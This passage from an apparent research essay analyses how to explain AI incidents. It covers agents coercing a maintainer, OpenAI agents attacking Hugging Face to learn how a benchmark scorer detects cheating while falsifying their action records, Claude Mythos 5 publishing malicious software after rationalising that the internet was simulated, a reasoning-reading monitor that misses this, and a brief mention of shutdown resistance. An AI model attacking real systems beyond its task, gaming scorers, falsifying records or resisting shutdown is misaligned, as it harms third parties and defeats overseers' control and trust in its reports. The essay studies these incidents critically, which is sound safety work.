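CHIVE leaves out methods that change a network's activations, which can reveal things the transcript doesn't. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models descriptions of real moral conflicts, with and without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of a small DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%, but only 113 of 500 answers openly acknowledged it. To find out where the suggestion acted, the researchers trained a module that edits activations so that the model behaves as if the suggestion were present or absent. They then checked the important locations by activation patching. Much of the effect passed through the words of the question and through apparently empty tokens such as punctuation and line breaks.

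No reader of the transcript would have guessed that. But Im and colleagues already knew from experiments on the prompt that the suggestion mattered, and they used their method to find where in the network it had its effect. CHIVE addresses a different question, so the method's success doesn't contradict CHIVE's result.

CHIVE also scores prediction, which Hempel ties closely to explanation and Cummins separates from it. The tools' readings didn't help anyone predict, and if Hempel is right, that counts heavily against them as explanations. Cummins's distinction would not make them explanations, because a remark that Gemma is probably thinking of a number between `min` and `max` is not a functional analysis of the mistake.

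The result also doesn't show that behavioural regularities are enough, because the transcript-only predictor wasn't given one. It read one conversation and relied on its general knowledge of how language models behave. The regularity about parameter names came from the experiments, and it explains why Gemma made the mistake with `max` and `min` but not with `a` and `b`. It doesn't explain why the names override arithmetic that Gemma has just done correctly.

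A traced circuit might explain that, and researchers could use CHIVE's claims to test one. They would trace how Gemma processes the original script, give the result to a predictor, and see whether it forecasts the effects of `upper` and `lower` better from that result than from the transcript. The main obstacle is that tracing takes a great deal of human work for every prompt, as Šekrst and Geld note, whereas CHIVE completes an investigation for about two dollars.

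## Investigations of single incidents in tested and deployed models

Gemma misread the same function in 26 of 30 answers, so researchers could edit the prompt and see whether the rate fell. Investigators of an incident usually have one sequence of events and no rate. For example, an autonomous agent published an article attacking a human maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, after he rejected code it had submitted. Anthropic (2026) describes the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, which is a claim about the agent's motive. To cite a regularity instead, investigators would need to know how often such agents attack people who reject their work, and one case can't show that.

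Collecting more records doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, and found four incidents across seven runs. In all four, the instructions for a security exercise said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Dividing seven by 481 million would give a meaningless rate, because in most of the other transcripts the model was not in that position.

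Such events are also hard to repeat. Investigators can't let a model attack real companies again, so they have to rerun the event in a simulation. If they want to know whether the model thought it was in a simulation the first time, the rerun changes the condition they are asking about.

### Explanation sketches

Historians also explain events they can't rerun, such as revolutions. According to *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), Hempel held in "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942) that historians' explanations have the same logical structure as explanations in the rest of science. Philosophers argued for years about whether historians have to appeal to laws, at least implicitly, a debate that Salmon traces to Hempel's paper.

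Historians rarely state laws. Hempel answered that they typically offer explanation sketches. A sketch indicates, more or less vaguely, which laws and conditions are relevant. Turning it into a full explanation takes further empirical research, and the sketch suggests where to look.

"The agent attacked the maintainer because he rejected its code" is a sketch in this sense. It names a condition and hints at a law about how agents treat people who obstruct them. It also suggests an experiment in which researchers run many copies of the agent, rejecting the work of some and accepting the work of others. "The agent went rogue" barely qualifies as a sketch because it suggests no particular experiment.

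A sketch may also be self-evidencing, with little evidence for it beyond the incident itself. Under Woodward's account, investigators still need more evidence, because they have to show that the incident would have been less likely without the supposed cause. This usually takes reruns or similar cases.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In The Decoder's early account, they broke in to steal solutions to a benchmark. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concludes that they broke in mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent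 six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

The agents' situation makes this plausible. In each task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks began exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained this way. An agent that already had the answer could therefore gain much more by learning how the scorer detects cheating than by stealing the answer.

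As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. The way the scorer actually worked gave them no reason to attack anyone, so an explanation of the attack has to include what they believed about the scorer.

METR also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment, and record every reason those agents wrote down:

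| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are almost equally common, but when the AI reader had to choose one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% of agents and solutions or other attempts for roughly 30%. METR did not check these classifications carefully and says the two motives are often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want to see other attempts for reasons besides copying a solution. The counts alone are therefore weak evidence against the theft explanation. The agents already had the flags, which is better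 evidence against it.

The claim also depends on how trustworthy the agents' written reasoning is. The agents tried hard to falsify the records of their actions, but a search of about 1,300 transcripts found no sign that they were planning to falsify their reasoning. That makes deliberate deception less likely, though their stated reasons may still be incomplete. The AI reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, so it may also have been too willing to accept stated reasons.

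Ambiguous instructions explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown in the prompt experiments, but they don't explain this attack. Agents often wrote that their actions were out of scope, and METR found none that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part.

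Nobody has tested the motive by rerunning the agents, for example by telling them that no scorer reads their transcripts and seeing whether they still attack. About 95% of the agents used an internal model that METR couldn't query, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either. The closest thing to a test happened by accident. One of the main coordinators on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its tasks. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if its only goal was to pass. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

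This account is a good explanation sketch. One law it suggests is that agents given impossible tasks look for ways to cheat. METR (2026) had already said in a June progress report that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. That generalisation came from earlier incidents, so citing it here isn't circular. But it includes no rate for these actions, and it covers so many kinds of cheating that nobody could have used it to predict an attack on Hugging Face.

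One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from the board. To test this, someone would have to compare them with agents trained differently, but the investigation's agreed scope excluded training.

### What Claude Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic had more ways to test its explanations because it could still run the models. In the most serious of its four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In July 2026, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic withdrew the claim in September, saying it should not have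 been so confident about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

The new explanation is that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on (biased reasoning) and was willing to risk harm to finish its task (recklessness). To test whether the model could recognise the real internet, the researchers first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident without its context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only about 1%.

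This rules out the idea that Mythos 5 couldn't recognise the signs. It is weaker evidence of bias, because only the original model had been told in its instructions that it was supposed to have no internet access. Even an unbiased reader would be slower to recognise the real internet after being told that. The copies also had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model only had to comment if the subject came up.

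Next, the researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the software, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it published the software, it almost never did. When the researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, the model acknowledged the possibility in 27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted a possible risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7%. At least some of these answers can't be honest reports of a settled belief.

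The reruns are the best evidence about causes. The researchers restarted the model from the point before it chose its plan and added signs that the internet was real. These signs raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without them. If it had gone ahead only because it thought the target was simulated, the added doubt should have made it go ahead less often.

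A blunter message had a much larger effect. When the model was told in one added line that the computer it was contacting was live on the public internet, it never published the software by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. The July explanation was therefore partly right, because what the model took to be real did affect its actions. Both results fit the rule that Mythos 5 carries on unless it has no room to doubt that the situation is real. Researchers could test this behavioural regularity with messages of intermediate strength.

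The researchers also tested whether the model continued partly because it had already started. They inserted a reminder to leave alone any system the task didn't name. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when three of its own steps came in between.

Anthropic also read the model's activations, using natural language autoencoders and a tool called the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. The readings suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. Anthropic calls this evidence weak, since the autoencoders' output can include fabrications and the lens gives only scores for single words. It treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful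 evidence that the network encoded an idea, but such agreement is not by itself evidence that the idea influenced the model's actions. CHIVE likewise treats causal claims based on such readings as no more than suggestive. The case for biased reasoning would be almost as strong without the activation readings.

Anthropic says that in practice it trusts models' written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That ranking seems wrong for this incident, because the honesty of those reports is part of the dispute. Relying on written reasoning can also cause automated monitors to fail. A monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

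### Two incidents that reruns made clearer

In another of the incidents, an internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided that it was a full replica. When it later realised its mistake, it immediately stopped its attack. Anthropic reran parts of the transcript, and the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Without the reruns, one would conclude that this model stops when it learns that its targets are real. The realisation may still have made stopping more likely, but it can't fully explain why the model stopped.

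Reruns supported Claude Opus 4.7's own account. The model recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise's network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This counts against the rival explanation that Opus 4.7 doesn't care whether it has permission. Its mistaken assumption seems to have affected its behaviour, although it was reckless not to check.

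### From an incident to a general claim

One incident is enough to show that something can happen. When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, which describes the model and its tests and usually includes a judgement of how dangerous the model is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. In a later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It could make this change without knowing what had caused the incidents.

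Similarly, METR found agents that knowingly risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for other agents. A few well-documented cases establish that agents can do this, whatever the reason. It is harder to show that something never happened. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did, but an AI reader could have missed others. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set containing its fourth incident.

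Researchers have to test an explanation of one incident in other settings before they can generalise it. Anthropic has started to do this for biased reasoning. It had already seen similar reasoning in a business simulation, where Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then found reasons to do it. It has since built a replica of the Mythos 5 exercise. In the replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the two newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The replica may therefore be weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

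The search for a cause in training was also inconclusive. Researchers found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, so the training tasks don't seem to have rewarded it directly. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This experiment tested a causal influence on the bias and gives developers something to change in later models, but it doesn't show where Mythos 5's bias came from.
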